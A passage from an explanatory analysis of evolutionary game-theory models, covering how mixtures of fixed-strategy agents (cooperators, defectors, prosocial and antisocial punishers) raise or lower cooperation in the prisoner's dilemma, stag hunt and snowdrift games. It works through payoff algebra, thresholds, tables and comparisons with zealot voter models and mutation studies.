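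A second test would keep the number of prosocial punishers constant while adding the other agents. For example, at r = 0.2 and with a 30% chance of copying the majority, prosocial punishers take over the lattice when agents of that kind occupy 15% of the sites. An experimenter could keep those agents and give another 15% of the sites to each of the other three kinds. Agents would then occupy 60% of the lattice, and any drop in cooperation among the remaining players could not come from a shortage of prosocial punishers. It could still come partly from crowding, because ordinary players would have fewer ordinary neighbours. The experiment would therefore also need a version that leaves the extra 45% of sites empty.

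Neither test shows which agents do the damage. To find out, the experimenter would have to pair prosocial punishers with one other kind of agent at a time. Antisocial punishers do the same harm as plain defectors and also fine cooperators, so comparing a pairing with antisocial punishers to one with plain defectors would show how much those fines matter. Pairing prosocial punishers with unconditional cooperators would show whether the latter can also hinder cooperation, as the lattice results suggest they might.

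Placing the mixture on hubs is another way to get around dilution. Prosocial punishers placed there needed to make up only 2% of participants for a full takeover at r = 0.5, and an equal mixture making up 8% would contain that many. If this mixture failed on the hubs, dilution would be a poor explanation, though defecting agents would also occupy some hubs and reach many players from them. The preprint reports comparing hub and random placement only for prosocial punishers.

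### One mixture out of many

Even a clean test of the equal mixture would cover only one combination of agents. Shen and colleagues tested each of the four kinds of agent alone and an equal mixture of all four. They didn't test other mixtures, so their results don't show whether cooperation falls steadily as other agents replace prosocial punishers or collapses once the replacements pass some threshold. A group with 70% prosocial punishers and 10% of each other kind might keep most of the gain in cooperation or lose nearly all of it.

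The centre is also unusual because it matches the ordinary players' starting mix. They begin evenly split among the four strategies, so adding an equal mixture of agents leaves each strategy at a quarter of the population, however many agents there are. In the well-mixed population, ordinary players at first earn exactly what they would without agents, and they are equally likely to meet each strategy when looking for someone to copy. The mixture starts to matter only once the players' own strategies have shifted. By contrast, adding prosocial punishers at a density of 0.5 immediately doubles that strategy's share of the population from 25% to 50%.

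The same mixture would look more helpful at first if most ordinary players started as defectors. If 90% of them defected, adding an equal mixture at a density of 0.5 would raise the cooperating share of the whole population from 10% to 23%. That increase might not change the final outcome, but this setup would test whether mixed agents can rescue a population that already defects. Starting the players at an even split instead tests whether mixed agents can stop cooperation from collapsing.

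Shen and colleagues also left some kinds of punishment out of the mixture. They excluded defectors who punish other defectors because earlier work had argued that these players help prosocial punishment emerge, which would have made the agents' effect harder to isolate. They excluded cooperators who punish other cooperators because that strategy is evolutionarily unstable, so players would soon abandon it.

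The second reason makes sense for ordinary players but not for agents, because an agent built to cooperate and fine other cooperators would keep doing so. The first reason matters more for interpreting the result. The experiment left out a kind of defector that may help prosocial punishers, and both kinds it included lower cooperation on their own. A more varied mixture might therefore have done less harm.

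### A second mixture experiment

In *Small Bots, Big Impact* (2023), Sharma, Guo and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later tested a mixture in a game without punishment, the optional prisoner's dilemma. Each player can cooperate, defect or opt out, and if either opts out, both receive the same small payoff. Players who opt out are called loners, and they take over a well-mixed population when no agents are added.

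Agents that always cooperated changed this outcome. With weak imitation, ordinary players could end up cooperating throughout the well-mixed population. Agents that chose among the three actions with equal probability produced a smaller gain. Sharma and colleagues write that the diversity of actions "reduces" the effect of cooperative agents, which is a weaker claim than the one about the four-way mixture. The weaker claim is consistent with the makeup of this mixture, in which a third of the agents' choices are cooperative and a third are defections, compared with half defections in the punishment game. But the games differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that the share of defection is what matters.

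Agents that always cooperated also raised cooperation on the lattice, but only when imitation was weaker than it had to be in the well-mixed population. At κ = 0.1, imitation was weak enough for these agents to raise cooperation in the well-mixed population, but on the lattice they lowered it among ordinary players, as did agents that always defected and agents that chose at random.

This experiment has the same problem with dilution as the earlier one. For the same number of agents, the random group cooperates a third as often as the cooperative group, so its gain should be smaller even if defecting and opting out did no harm. Unlike the specialists in the punishment game, a single agent here can cooperate in one round and defect in the next. In a large well-mixed population this should make little difference, since players meet so many agents that the average is the same. On a lattice,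 a specialist that defects harms the same four neighbours for the whole run, while an agent that chooses at random spreads its defections over time. The lattice results from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Sharma and colleagues also used equal proportions. No published study appears to vary the shares of the four kinds of agent in the punishment game, so it is unknown how large a majority of prosocial punishers a mixed group would need to raise cooperation.

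## Why does an equal mixture cancel the gain?

An equal mixture contains as many agents that fine cooperators as agents that fine defectors, so their fines cancel out. Ordinary players still have the usual reason to defect, and prosocial punishers must keep paying to fine agents that never change. The mixture also gives players equal numbers of cooperators and defectors to copy. Together, these effects lower cooperation when it is high, but when imitation is weak, the same mixture can raise cooperation from a very low level.

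Shen and colleagues solved their equations numerically, because the four strategies and the exponentials in the Fermi rule make a stability analysis difficult. The payoffs contain no exponentials, so they are easy to compare by hand. The algebra below uses the equations in the supplement but doesn't appear in the preprint.

### What each kind of agent does to payoffs

Let x, y, z and w be the shares of ordinary players who use C, D, CP and DP. With an equal mixture of agents at density ρ, the average payoffs of a prosocial punisher and a defector in a well-mixed population are

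Π_CP = [x + z + ρ/2 − (r + γ)(y + ρ/4) − (r + γ + β)(w + ρ/4)] / (1 + ρ)

Π_D = [(1 + r)(x + ρ/4) + (1 + r − β)(z + ρ/4)] / (1 + ρ).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the prosocial punisher's payoff lead over the defector. The terms containing ρ are the agents' contribution to that lead. Before dividing by 1 + ρ, they add up to

(ρ/4)[2 − (r + γ) − (r + γ + β) − (1 + r) − (1 + r − β)] = −ρ(r + γ/2).

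The fine β cancels because it appears once with a minus sign, where antisocial agents fine the prosocial punisher, and once with a plus sign, where prosocial agents fine the defector.

The table below shows the result of the same subtraction for each kind of agent separately. The numbers in brackets are for r = 0.2, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1.

| Agents added | Change in CP's lead over D, per unit of agents | Change in C's lead over D, per unit of agents |
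|---|---|---|
| C | −r (−0.2) | −r (−0.2) |
| D | −(r + γ) (−0.3) | −r (−0.2) |
| CP | β − r (+0.1) | β − r (+0.1) |
| DP | −(r + γ + β) (−0.6) | −(r + β) (−0.5) |
| Equal mixture | −(r + γ/2) (−0.25) | −r (−0.2) |

Only prosocial punishers increase the lead. Unconditional cooperators lower it because a defector earns r more from them than a cooperator does. Plain defectors also make the prosocial punisher lose γ, and antisocial punishers add a fine to that loss.

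In the last column, the equal mixture has the same effect as unconditional cooperators alone. An ordinary player choosing between plain cooperation and plain defection therefore has the same payoff incentive as if none of the agents punished. The mixture is worse for prosocial punishers because half of the agents defect, and punishers lose γ in payoff each time they meet one of those agents.

A larger fine wouldn't help. If β were 3 instead of 0.3, each unit of prosocial punishers would add 2.8 to the lead and each unit of antisocial punishers would subtract 3.3, so the equal mixture would still contribute −0.25. This result depends on the model assuming that both kinds of punisher impose the same fine. If prosocial punishers could impose larger fines than antisocial ones, part of their contribution would remain.

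A negative contribution from the agents can still raise the prosocial punishers' lead, because payoffs are averages over all meetings. If L is the punishers' lead in meetings with ordinary players and a is the agents' contribution from the table, the overall lead is (L + ρa)/(1 + ρ). The agents therefore move the lead towards a, which raises it if L is below a. When every ordinary player defects, L is −0.3, and an equal mixture at a density of 0.5 raises the lead slightly to −0.28. When every ordinary player is a prosocial punisher, L is +0.1, and the same mixture lowers the lead to −0.02.

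### Dilution or interference?

The payoffs help separate dilution, the shortage of prosocial punishers, from interference by the other agents. In one unit of the mixture, the quarter that are prosocial punishers still add 0.025 to the punisher's lead over the defector. The other three quarters interfere by subtracting 0.275, 11 times as much. Antisocial punishers account for 0.15, plain defectors for 0.075 and unconditional cooperators for 0.05.

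But this doesn't show that interference was necessary for cooperation to collapse. Testing that requires comparing the mixture with prosocial punishers alone at a quarter of the mixture's total density. The table gives the final share of ordinary players who cooperate when r is 0.2, calculated from the preprint's equations for a well-mixed population.

| κ | Starting strategies | CP agents alone, ρ = 0.125 | Equal mixture, ρ = 0.5 |
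|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | even split | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | all CP | 100% | 1% |
| 1 | even split | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | even split | 100% | 48% |

The first row uses the main experiment's imitation strength and starting mix. Dilution alone can explain the result there, because a quarter as many prosocial punishers would have failed even without the other agents. At weaker imitation strengths, this smaller group brings everyone to cooperate on its own, so the other three kinds of agent cause all of the losses in the last two rows.

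The second row shows that interference also matters at κ = 0.1. If everyone already punishes defectors, a few stray defectors would earn 0.1 less than everyone else. A small group of prosocial punishers does not disrupt that state, but the equal mixture does destroy it. So the mixture in the main experiment had too few prosocial punishers to establish cooperation, and its other agents would have broken down cooperation that already existed.

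### How many punishers can other agents replace?

Suppose a designer starts with a group made up only of prosocial punishers and replaces a share q of them with another kind of agent. The group's contribution to the punisher's lead over the defector is then (1 − q)(β − r) + qa, where a is the new agent's contribution from the first table. Setting this to zero gives the share at which the group's payoff advantage disappears:

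- (β − r)/β if the replacements are unconditional cooperators
- (β − r)/(β + γ) if they are plain defectors
- (β − r)/(2β + γ) if they are antisocial punishers.

With r = 0.2, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, these shares are one third, one quarter and one seventh. One unconditional cooperator cancels the payoff contribution of two prosocial punishers, one plain defector cancels that of three, and one antisocial punisher cancels that of six.

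Replacing a third of the punishers with unconditional cooperators would eliminate the whole payoff advantage. This is the least obvious case, since unconditional cooperators never defect or fine anyone.

The thresholds depend heavily on the dilemma strength, r. At r = 0.1, they rise to two thirds, one half and two sevenths, because each prosocial punisher then contributes 0.2 instead of 0.1. As r approaches 0.3, they shrink to zero. Above that point, even a group of only prosocial punishers contributes negatively, because the fine is smaller than the gain from defecting.

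If equal numbers of the other three kinds replace prosocial punishers, the limit is 3(β − r)/(4β + 2γ), or about 21%. A group with 70% prosocial punishers and 10% of each other kind has 30% replaced, so it is past this limit and contributes −0.04. The equal mixture has 75% replaced, which is far past the limit.

These thresholds are for payoffs, and cooperation won't necessarily collapse when a group crosses them. A group can contribute slightly less than zero and still leave prosocial punishers better off than without agents, for example when most ordinary players defect. Players may also copy the agents despite a small payoff disadvantage.

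### Can a population of punishers survive the mixture?

Prosocial punishment has little chance to establish itself from the even split that Shen and colleagues started with. A more favourable test starts with a population in which every ordinary player is already a prosocial punisher.

Without agents, unconditional cooperators can drift into this population because they earn as much as the punishers. *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* reports simulations of finite populations in which defectors are temporarily suppressed and the mix of cooperators and punishers changes only by chance (neutral drift).

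Agents that always defect end this tie. In an equal mixture, half of the agents defect, so prosocial punishers have to keep paying γ to fine them. An unconditional cooperator saves this cost and therefore earns more than the punishers by

(ργ/2)/(1 + ρ).

This is positive for any ρ above zero. At a density of 0.5, it is about 0.017 per meeting, and it lasts as long as the agents remain.

A defector who appears in the same population earns more than the punishers by

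[ρ(r + γ/2) − (β − r)]/(1 + ρ).

With r = 0.2, this becomes positive once ρ is above 0.4, where agents make up about 29% of the total population. At a density of 0.5, the defector's lead is also about 0.017.

Below a density of 0.4, defectors can still invade after free riders have replaced some of the punishers. An unconditional cooperator earns more than a defector only if prosocial punishers outnumber antisocial ones by more than r/β of the whole population, which is two thirds here. The punishing agents in the mixture cancel each other out, so that entire margin must come from the ordinary players. At a density of 0.2, at least 80% of them must be prosocial punishers, even if none are antisocial. At 0.5, a defector and an unconditional cooperator earn the same even if all the ordinary players are prosocial punishers.

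These payoff comparisons all describe one state of the population, so they don't show where it will end up. The lead of 0.017 is also small. With κ = 0.1, a punisher that compares itself with a player earning 0.017 more switches 54% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected if their payoffs were equal. Payoffs alone would therefore erode punishment slowly.

The agents speed this up by giving the punishers other strategies to copy. At a density of 0.5, a quarter of the whole population are agents that are not prosocial punishers. At κ = 0.1, about 12% of an ordinary player's comparisons lead it to give up prosocial punishment, and at first there is nobody to switch back. As punishers become scarcer, defecting earns a higher payoff, and cooperation falls to the 1% shown in the second table.

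### The mixture as a set of examples

The effect of a group of prosocial punishers also depends on ordinary players copying them. If ordinary players met the agents but copied only one another, with r at 0.2, ρ at 0.5 and an even split at the start, both kinds of defector would earn more than both kinds of cooperator from the beginning. Cooperation would then die out, even though all the agents punished defectors.

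Nakajima and Masuda similarly distinguish agents that other players copy from the "cooperation facilitators" in an earlier model by Mobilia. Facilitators cooperate with cooperators and don't play with defectors. They change payoffs, but nobody copies them, so cooperation doesn't always take over in Mobilia's model. When players do copy the agents and payoffs make no difference, everybody moves towards the agents' strategy if the agents all use the same one. For example, with 50 agents and 50 ordinary players already using the agents' strategy, the number of ordinary players using it is twice as likely to rise as to fall.

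An equal mixture pulls in four directions at once. In the preprint's equations, the part of the change in strategy i that comes from copying agents is proportional to

(ρ/4) × the sum over other strategies j of [x_j P(j→i) − x_i P(i→j)].

Here x_i is the share of ordinary players using strategy i, and P is the switching probability from the Fermi rule. The factor ρ/4 is the same for every strategy because there are equal numbers of each kind of agent. A player who considers copying an agent therefore picks one of the four strategies with equal probability, then compares payoffs to decide whether to adopt it.

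This is like mutation, except that payoffs influence which changes occur. The myopic best response rule also works this way in a well-mixed population, so adding an equal mixture makes players who copy one another behave partly as if they used that rule.

If players copy completely at random, every P is one half and payoffs no longer matter. The share of each strategy then changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = [ρ/(1 + ρ)](1/4 − x_i).

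An equal mixture of fixed-strategy agents pulls each strategy's share of the ordinary players towards a quarter. Two of the four strategies cooperate, so the mixture pulls cooperation towards one half. At a fixed-agent density of 0.5, a population that starts with 90% cooperation initially loses 13 percentage points per unit of time, and one that starts with 10% gains 13. Prosocial punishers alone would pull cooperation towards 100% from either starting point.

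When players pay attention to payoffs, they switch to defection much more readily than to cooperation. In the final state at κ = 0.1, almost all ordinary players are plain defectors or antisocial punishers. A plain defector switches about 7% of the time when it compares itself with an agent that cooperates unconditionally, and 3% of the time when the agent is a prosocial punisher. An ordinary unconditional cooperator who compares itself with a plain defector switches 93% of the time. The agents show both kinds of behaviour equally often, but ordinary players rarely adopt the cooperative ones, so only about 1% of ordinary players cooperate.

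When imitation is weaker, players reject fewer of the cooperative examples, so cooperation ends up higher with the mixture than with no agents.

### Opposing agents and noise

Physicists have found the same connection between opposing agents and randomness in the voter model, where people copy the opinion of a randomly chosen person and there are no payoffs. In the "noisy" version, people can also change their opinions spontaneously. Fixed-strategy agents in these models are usually called zealots, although according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), the term originally covered people who favoured one opinion without being fully committed to it.

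Khalil, San Miguel and Toral (2017), in *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model*, showed that when each of two opinions has the same number of zealots, the effect on everyone else is exactly the same as removing the zealots and adding noise. Suppose there are N ordinary voters and z zealots, half on each side. If a is the rate of spontaneous change and h is the rate of copying, the zealots raise the first to

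a + zh/[2(N + z)]

and reduce the second to hN/(N + z). With 100 voters, 25 zealots on each side, no spontaneous change to begin with and h = 1, each voter behaves as if it switched to the opposite opinion at a rate of 1/6 for no reason at all. Copying among the ordinary voters slows by a third.

Without zealots and with little noise, a finite group of voters spends most of its time close to agreement on one opinion or the other. Khalil and colleagues found that just one zealot on each side removes this tendency if all the voters can copy both zealots. If one side has more zealots, they add a bias towards that side as well as noise.

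The prisoner's dilemma with punishment has four strategies, so a model with more than two opinions matches it more closely. Khalil and Galla (2020), in *Zealots in multi-state noisy voter models*, studied any number of opinions. In their equations, the share of zealots holding an opinion plays the same role as the rate at which people switch to it spontaneously. In an equal mixture at a density of 0.5, each kind of agent makes up a twelfth of the population, so by this measure the mixture is equivalent to a mutation rate of one twelfth towards each strategy. They also found that with three or more opinions and equal numbers of zealots for each, near-unanimity is never the most likely outcome.

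These results apply to the punishment game only when copying is close to random. The voter model has no payoffs, so it can't reproduce the strong preference for copying defectors at κ = 0.1, or the fines and costs that the agents impose.

### What mutation does to punishment

In Shen and colleagues' mutation experiment, frequent random switching led to defection even though the density of prosocial punishers was kept at 0.5. They tested r at 0.2 and 0.25 and mutation rates from one in ten billion up to 1. Random switching can therefore undo the gain even when there are no fewer prosocial punishers and no fixed-strategy agents that defect.

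The mixture isn't exactly like mutation. Mutation changes players' strategies regardless of payoff, while players usually don't copy an agent if doing so would lower their payoff. Mutation also affects payoffs only by changing what ordinary players do, whereas agents in the mixture affect them directly by defecting and imposing fines.

If mutation picks strategies evenly, then at a mutation rate of 1 every update is random and about half of the players cooperate. The full defection that Shen and colleagues describe under frequent mutation therefore can't hold all the way up to that rate. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010) reports that in its own model, too, strategies become random regardless of the game as the mutation rate approaches 1. It also found that large mutation rates below this limit helped defectors spread.

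In some other punishment games, mutation helps. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009) found that moderate mutation rates could produce high cooperation in a public goods game even when participation was compulsory. At low mutation rates, cooperation was possible only if participation was voluntary. *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) found almost complete defection at low mutation rates and a majority of cooperators and punishers at high ones. As the mutation rate approached 1, each of the three strategies in that game settled near a third of the population.

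One likely reason for the difference is that neither of these results involved antisocial punishers. If random switching produces cooperators, defectors and prosocial punishers equally often, two thirds of the new strategies cooperate, and nothing offsets the fines on defectors. The payoffs in Shen and colleagues' game show how much this could matter. An equal mixture of only C, D and CP agents would change the prosocial punisher's lead over the defector by

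(β − γ − 3r)/3

per unit of agents. With r = 0.2, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, this is −0.13, about half the damage done by the four-way mixture. It becomes positive if the fine is larger than 0.7. Once antisocial punishers join the mixture in equal numbers, no fine is large enough.

Hauser, Nowak and Rand (2016), in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, concluded that punishment did not promote cooperation in a population that explored strategies at random when antisocial punishment was possible. This fits the explanation above. Public goods games have different payoffs from the two-player game, so the formula above can't predict where any of these studies would find a change. But it suggests why it matters so much whether a model allows defectors to punish.

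The assumption that mutation is equally likely to produce any strategy also matters. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced it with other plausible patterns, in which some strategies were harder to reach from others. Cooperation fell in both a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with altruistic punishment. An equal mixture corresponds to equally likely mutations, so it isn't necessarily the worst case for cooperation.

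An uneven mixture of agents is simpler than the patterns studied, because an agent is equally available for a player to copy, whatever strategy that player currently uses. Under purely random copying, ordinary players end up with the same mix of strategies as the agents. A group of agents with 70% prosocial punishers and 10% of each other kind would therefore lead to 80% cooperation, even though it slightly reduces the prosocial punisher's payoff lead at r = 0.2. As players pay more attention to payoffs, the agents' mix predicts their behavior less well.

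## Is a mixture no more than its average, and can defecting agents ever help?

In a large well-mixed population, a group of agents affects ordinary players only through the group's average cooperation rate. Seven agents that always cooperate and three that always defect have the same effect as ten that each cooperate 70% of the time. Adding defectors lowers that average, which makes cooperation harder to reach in a stag hunt but can bring every ordinary player to cooperate in a snowdrift game.

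The agents' behaviour averages out in a mixture, but cooperation can respond very unevenly to that average. A mixture's result can therefore differ from the average of the results its members would produce separately. In the punishment game with r at 0.2 and κ at 0.1, the results for the four kinds of agent added separately average at least 27% cooperation, while the equal mixture left 1%.

### Why specialists and randomisers have the same effect

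Guo and colleagues add y agents per ordinary player, and each agent cooperates with probability φ in every game. If a share x of ordinary players cooperate, the chance that a randomly met partner cooperates is

q = (x + yφ)/(1 + y).

With R = 1 and P = 0, a cooperator earns q + (1 − q)S on average and a defector earns qT. The cooperator's lead is therefore

π_C − π_D = S − q(S + T − 1).

The agents appear in this formula only through q. If they are replaced with specialists, a share φ of whom always cooperate while the rest always defect, there are yφ cooperative agents per ordinary player. This equals the average number of cooperating agents before, so q is unchanged. In an infinite population, each player's payoff is an average over so many meetings that chance does not affect it. Under the replicator equation, ordinary players copy only one another, so the agents can affect the outcome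 only through q.

The equivalence also holds when players can copy agents, as long as they copy the action they see, because a player who looks at a random agent sees cooperation with probability φ in both cases. The same reasoning applies to the punishment game, where the equal mixture is equivalent to agents that each pick one of the four strategies at random in every meeting. Sharma and colleagues use the equivalence in their model. Their equations for agents that choose at random among cooperating, defecting and opting out add ρ/3 of each action.

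Setting the cooperator's lead to zero gives q̂ = S/(S + T − 1), the tipping point of a stag hunt or the resting point of a snowdrift game. When agents are present, the corresponding share of ordinary players is

x* = q̂ + y(q̂ − φ).

Agents help in a stag hunt when φ is above q̂, because they lower the tipping point, and in a snowdrift game when φ is below q̂, because they raise the resting point. The same group of agents can therefore help in one game and do harm in the other.

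Guo and colleagues' three theorems compare q̂ with the lowest and highest possible values of q. The lowest is yφ/(1 + y), when no ordinary player cooperates, and the highest is (1 + yφ)/(1 + y), when all of them do.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone ends up defecting, whatever y and φ are.
- In the stag hunt, everyone ends up cooperating if the lowest value is at least q̂, and defecting if the highest value is at most q̂. In between, the outcome depends on where the population starts.
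- In the snowdrift game, everyone ends up cooperating if the highest value is at most q̂, and defecting if the lowest value is at least q̂. In between, the population settles at x*.

These results hold from any starting point at which some ordinary players cooperate and some defect.

### How many defecting agents can a stag hunt absorb?

With S = −0.2 and T = 0.6, the tipping point is one third. To guarantee cooperation, the agents must supply that third by themselves, because in the worst case almost no ordinary player cooperates. The condition yφ/(1 + y) ≥ 1/3 becomes

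y ≥ 1/(3φ − 1).

If all the agents cooperate, half as many agents as ordinary players are enough. If half of them defect, it takes twice as many agents as ordinary players. If two thirds or more defect, no number is enough, because even a population made up almost entirely of agents would cooperate too rarely. With equal numbers of agents and ordinary players, the guarantee fails once more than a third of the agents defect.

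Counting the two kinds separately, each cooperative agent per ordinary player lowers the tipping point by 2/3, and each defecting agent per ordinary player raises it by 1/3. Two defecting agents therefore cancel one cooperative agent in this game. When cooperation is riskier, fewer defecting agents are needed. In a harsher stag hunt that Guo and colleagues also use, with S = −0.5 and a tipping point of 5/9, 0.8 defecting agents cancel one cooperative agent.

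A group of agents that fails to guarantee cooperation can still make it more likely. With y = 1 and half of the agents defecting, the tipping point falls from 33% cooperators among ordinary players to 17%. A population that starts with 25% cooperators would then reach full cooperation instead of the full defection it would reach without agents. If 90% of the agents defect instead, the tipping point rises to 57%. With two always-defecting agents per ordinary player, cooperation dies out no matter how many ordinary players cooperate at the start.

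### How defecting agents repair cooperation in the snowdrift game

With S = 0.5 and T = 1.2, cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting until 5/7 of the population (about 71%) cooperates. At that point, both yield 0.857.

When agents that always defect join at y = 0.4, they make up 2/7 of the population. Even if every ordinary player cooperates, the cooperating share only just reaches 5/7, so no ordinary player can gain by defecting, and they all end up cooperating. Always-cooperating agents have the opposite effect at y = 2.5, where they make up 5/7 of the population. They supply all the cooperation it can sustain, so every ordinary player ends up defecting.

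A designer who had added those 2.5 cooperative agents per ordinary player could keep them all and reverse the result by adding defecting agents. In this game, one defecting agent per ordinary player offsets the 2.5 cooperative ones and brings cooperation back to 71%, and 1.4 bring it to 100%.

The table shows how many agents per ordinary player guarantee that every ordinary player cooperates, for the two games above.

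| Share of agents that cooperate | Stag hunt | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | impossible | 0.4 |
| 25% | impossible | 0.62 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.33 |
| 75% | 0.8 | impossible |
| 100% | 0.5 | impossible |

An even split of cooperative and defecting agents works in both games, because 50% lies above the stag hunt's tipping point and below the snowdrift game's resting point. For each game, it is the most expensive option in the table that works, but a designer who doesn't know which game people are playing might still prefer it.

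In the snowdrift game, defecting agents help only in the sense that they raise cooperation among ordinary players, which is the usual measure. They don't raise it in the population as a whole. Ordinary players offset defecting agents just as they offset cooperative ones, but *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) shows that this has a limit. Once there are enough committed defectors to hold total cooperation below the resting point, it falls even though all the remaining players cooperate.

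The payoffs support this. At y = 0.4, with defecting agents present, all ordinary players cooperate and each earns 0.857, the same as without agents. At y = 1, they still all cooperate but earn only 0.75. With four always-cooperating agents per ordinary player, no ordinary player cooperates and each earns 0.96. This last case is a complete failure by the standard measure, yet it is the one in which ordinary players earn the most. Defecting agents restore the cooperation rate here by making ordinary players do work that the agents have stopped doing.

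### The prisoner's dilemma, and what copying changes

Agents can't make cooperation the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma in this model because they can only change q, and defecting has a higher payoff at every value of q. In Guo and colleagues' example, with S = −0.2 and T = 1.3, the defector's advantage is 0.2 if nobody else cooperates and 0.3 if everybody does. Agents can change the advantage within that range but can't reduce it to zero.

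The agents do affect how fast cooperation declines. From an even split, cooperation initially falls by 0.063 per unit of time without agents. With 0.95 agents per ordinary player, it falls by 0.035 if the agents always cooperate and by 0.029 if they always defect. Cooperation lasts longer in both cases because players who happen to look at an agent don't copy it, so they switch strategies less often. Cooperative agents slow the decline slightly less because they give defectors more to exploit.

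Once players can copy agents, the theorem no longer applies, because cooperative agents keep turning players into cooperators. Defecting agents likewise keep turning players into defectors, so a mixed group of agents can never keep every ordinary player cooperating. The table shows the share of ordinary players who end up cooperating when r is 0.2 and there is one agent for every two ordinary players, calculated from the Fermi equations for a well-mixed population.

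| Share of agents that cooperate | κ = 1 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 90% | 82% | 7% |
| 75% | 61% | 5% |
| 50% | 36% | 3% |

At κ = 1, the first few defecting agents reduce cooperation the most. Replacing a tenth of the cooperative agents with defecting ones lowers cooperation among ordinary players by 18 percentage points, and no number of defecting agents is small enough to be harmless. But cooperation does not collapse. When the agents are evenly split, 36% of ordinary players still cooperate, in a game where nobody would cooperate without agents.

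Copying can also reverse the snowdrift result. In the same game, with one agent for every two ordinary players, always-defecting agents bring cooperation to 99% and always-cooperating agents bring it to 58% at κ = 0.01, where players nearly always copy the higher earner. At κ = 1, the figures are 11% and 100% respectively. Guo and colleagues found the same reversal with agents that cooperated 10% or 90% of the time. Defecting agents therefore help only if people respond to the incentive the agents create and largely ignore the example they set. Anyone proposing to use them on real people would need to know which effect is stronger, because a wrong guess could do serious damage.

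### Imperfect cooperators are not part-time defectors

Masuda tested agents that don't always cooperate and found that those with a 10% chance of defecting produced almost as much cooperation among ordinary players as agents that always cooperated, under both weak and strong selection. The number of agents mattered much more than their reliability. When selection was weak (w = 0.1), nearly everyone cooperated even with a temptation of 2.5, unless the agents were both few and unreliable.

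In Masuda's model, an agent cooperates with probability p and otherwise updates like an ordinary player, by copying someone in proportion to fitness. If most of the population cooperates, an agent that lapses will usually copy a cooperator. It therefore defects less often as cooperation spreads, and never at full cooperation. Because these agents aren't fixed defectors, the result doesn't show that a mixed group can tolerate a few defectors.

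Under the same copying rule, it matters a good deal whether an unreliable agent sometimes copies others or always defects. Take w = 0.1, T = 1.5 and one agent for every ten ordinary players. If every agent cooperates with p = 0.9 and otherwise copies others, all the ordinary players still end up cooperating. If instead a tenth of the agents always defect and the rest always cooperate, solving Masuda's equation shows that 84% of the ordinary players cooperate.

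### When the average isn't enough

The averaging argument assumes that every meeting is a fresh draw from a large population and that ordinary players copy actions. If either assumption fails, a mixture of specialists can produce different results from a group of identical agents with the same average.

Fixed groups are the simplest case. *The art of compensation* (2022) studies a game in which a group avoids a collective loss only if enough members contribute, and each group contains a set number of agents. Adding agents that never contribute changes nothing if the number of people and the threshold stay the same. Adding agents that always contribute has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Suppose the people in a group are one contribution short, and the group has two agents that average one contribution between them. If one agent always contributes and the other never does, the group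 always succeeds. If each contributes half the time, neither contributes in a quarter of the games, and the group fails. This difference would disappear if each group drew its agents afresh from a large pool, because the number of agents that always contribute would then vary too.

A group's effect also depends on where its agents are in the network. Guo and colleagues placed agents on networks of 10,000 nodes, with an average of four neighbours each. When they assigned ten agents to the best-connected nodes of a scale-free network, changing how often those ten cooperated noticeably changed cooperation among everyone else, especially in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Ten agents in random positions had almost no influence. So two groups with the same average can have very different effects if one has its cooperators on the best-connected nodes and the other has its defectors there.

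The benefit of defecting agents in the snowdrift game can also disappear on networks. With T = 1.4, S = 0.5 and agents on nearly half the nodes, Guo and colleagues found less cooperation than without agents on a square lattice, a random network and a scale-free network. In a well-mixed population with the same settings and κ at 0.1, always-defecting agents would raise cooperation from 56% to about 75%. Part of the reason for the difference may be that, with agents on nearly half the sites of a lattice, about one ordinary player in 18 has only agents to copy. On the scale-free network, defecting agents promoted cooperation again when Guo and colleagues moved them to the least-connected nodes, where few players could copy them.

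### Agents that succeed by defecting occasionally

*Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing averaging directly. It compares three set-ups of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agents cooperated 90% of the time on average.

- In the discrete set-up, nine agents in ten always cooperated and one in ten always defected.
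- In the continuous set-up, every agent cooperated to a degree of 0.9 and received the corresponding expected payoff.
- In the mixed set-up, every agent chose to cooperate with probability 0.9 and received the payoff from whatever it actually did.

On a lattice where each player had eight neighbours, with κ at 0.1, the first two kinds of group suppressed cooperation among ordinary players when r was below about 0.13, although clusters of cooperators could have survived there without agents. In harder dilemmas they raised cooperation slightly, but it stayed below 10% even with agents on half the sites. The agents in the mixed set-up raised cooperation at every dilemma strength tested, and more of them raised it further. (Si and colleagues call this strong imitation, while Shen and colleagues call the same value of κ weak.)

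Occasional defection helps because it lets an agent earn as much as a defector. An agent that cooperates to a degree of 0.9 always earns 0.9r less per neighbour than a defector in the same surroundings, so players who follow payoffs rarely copy it. An agent that cooperates with probability 0.9 earns the defector's payoff in one round out of ten, and if it has more cooperating neighbours than a nearby defector in that round, it earns more.

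Si and colleagues illustrate this with a player who has an agent on one side and a constant defector on the other. In this round the agent defects and collects 3(1 + r). Four of the defector's neighbours are agents. If two of these agents cooperate, the defector collects 2(1 + r), and the player copies the agent. If all four cooperate, the defector collects 4(1 + r), and the player copies the defector. Over time the ordinary players split into two groups, one that uses the agents' strategy and one that always defects.

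The example also makes the questionable assumption that players copy an agent's underlying probability of cooperating, which they would have to infer from many rounds. The player sees the agent defect and do well, and responds by cooperating 90% of the time. A player who copied what the agent had just done would defect. If people copy visible actions, the advantage of these agents could disappear or become a disadvantage.

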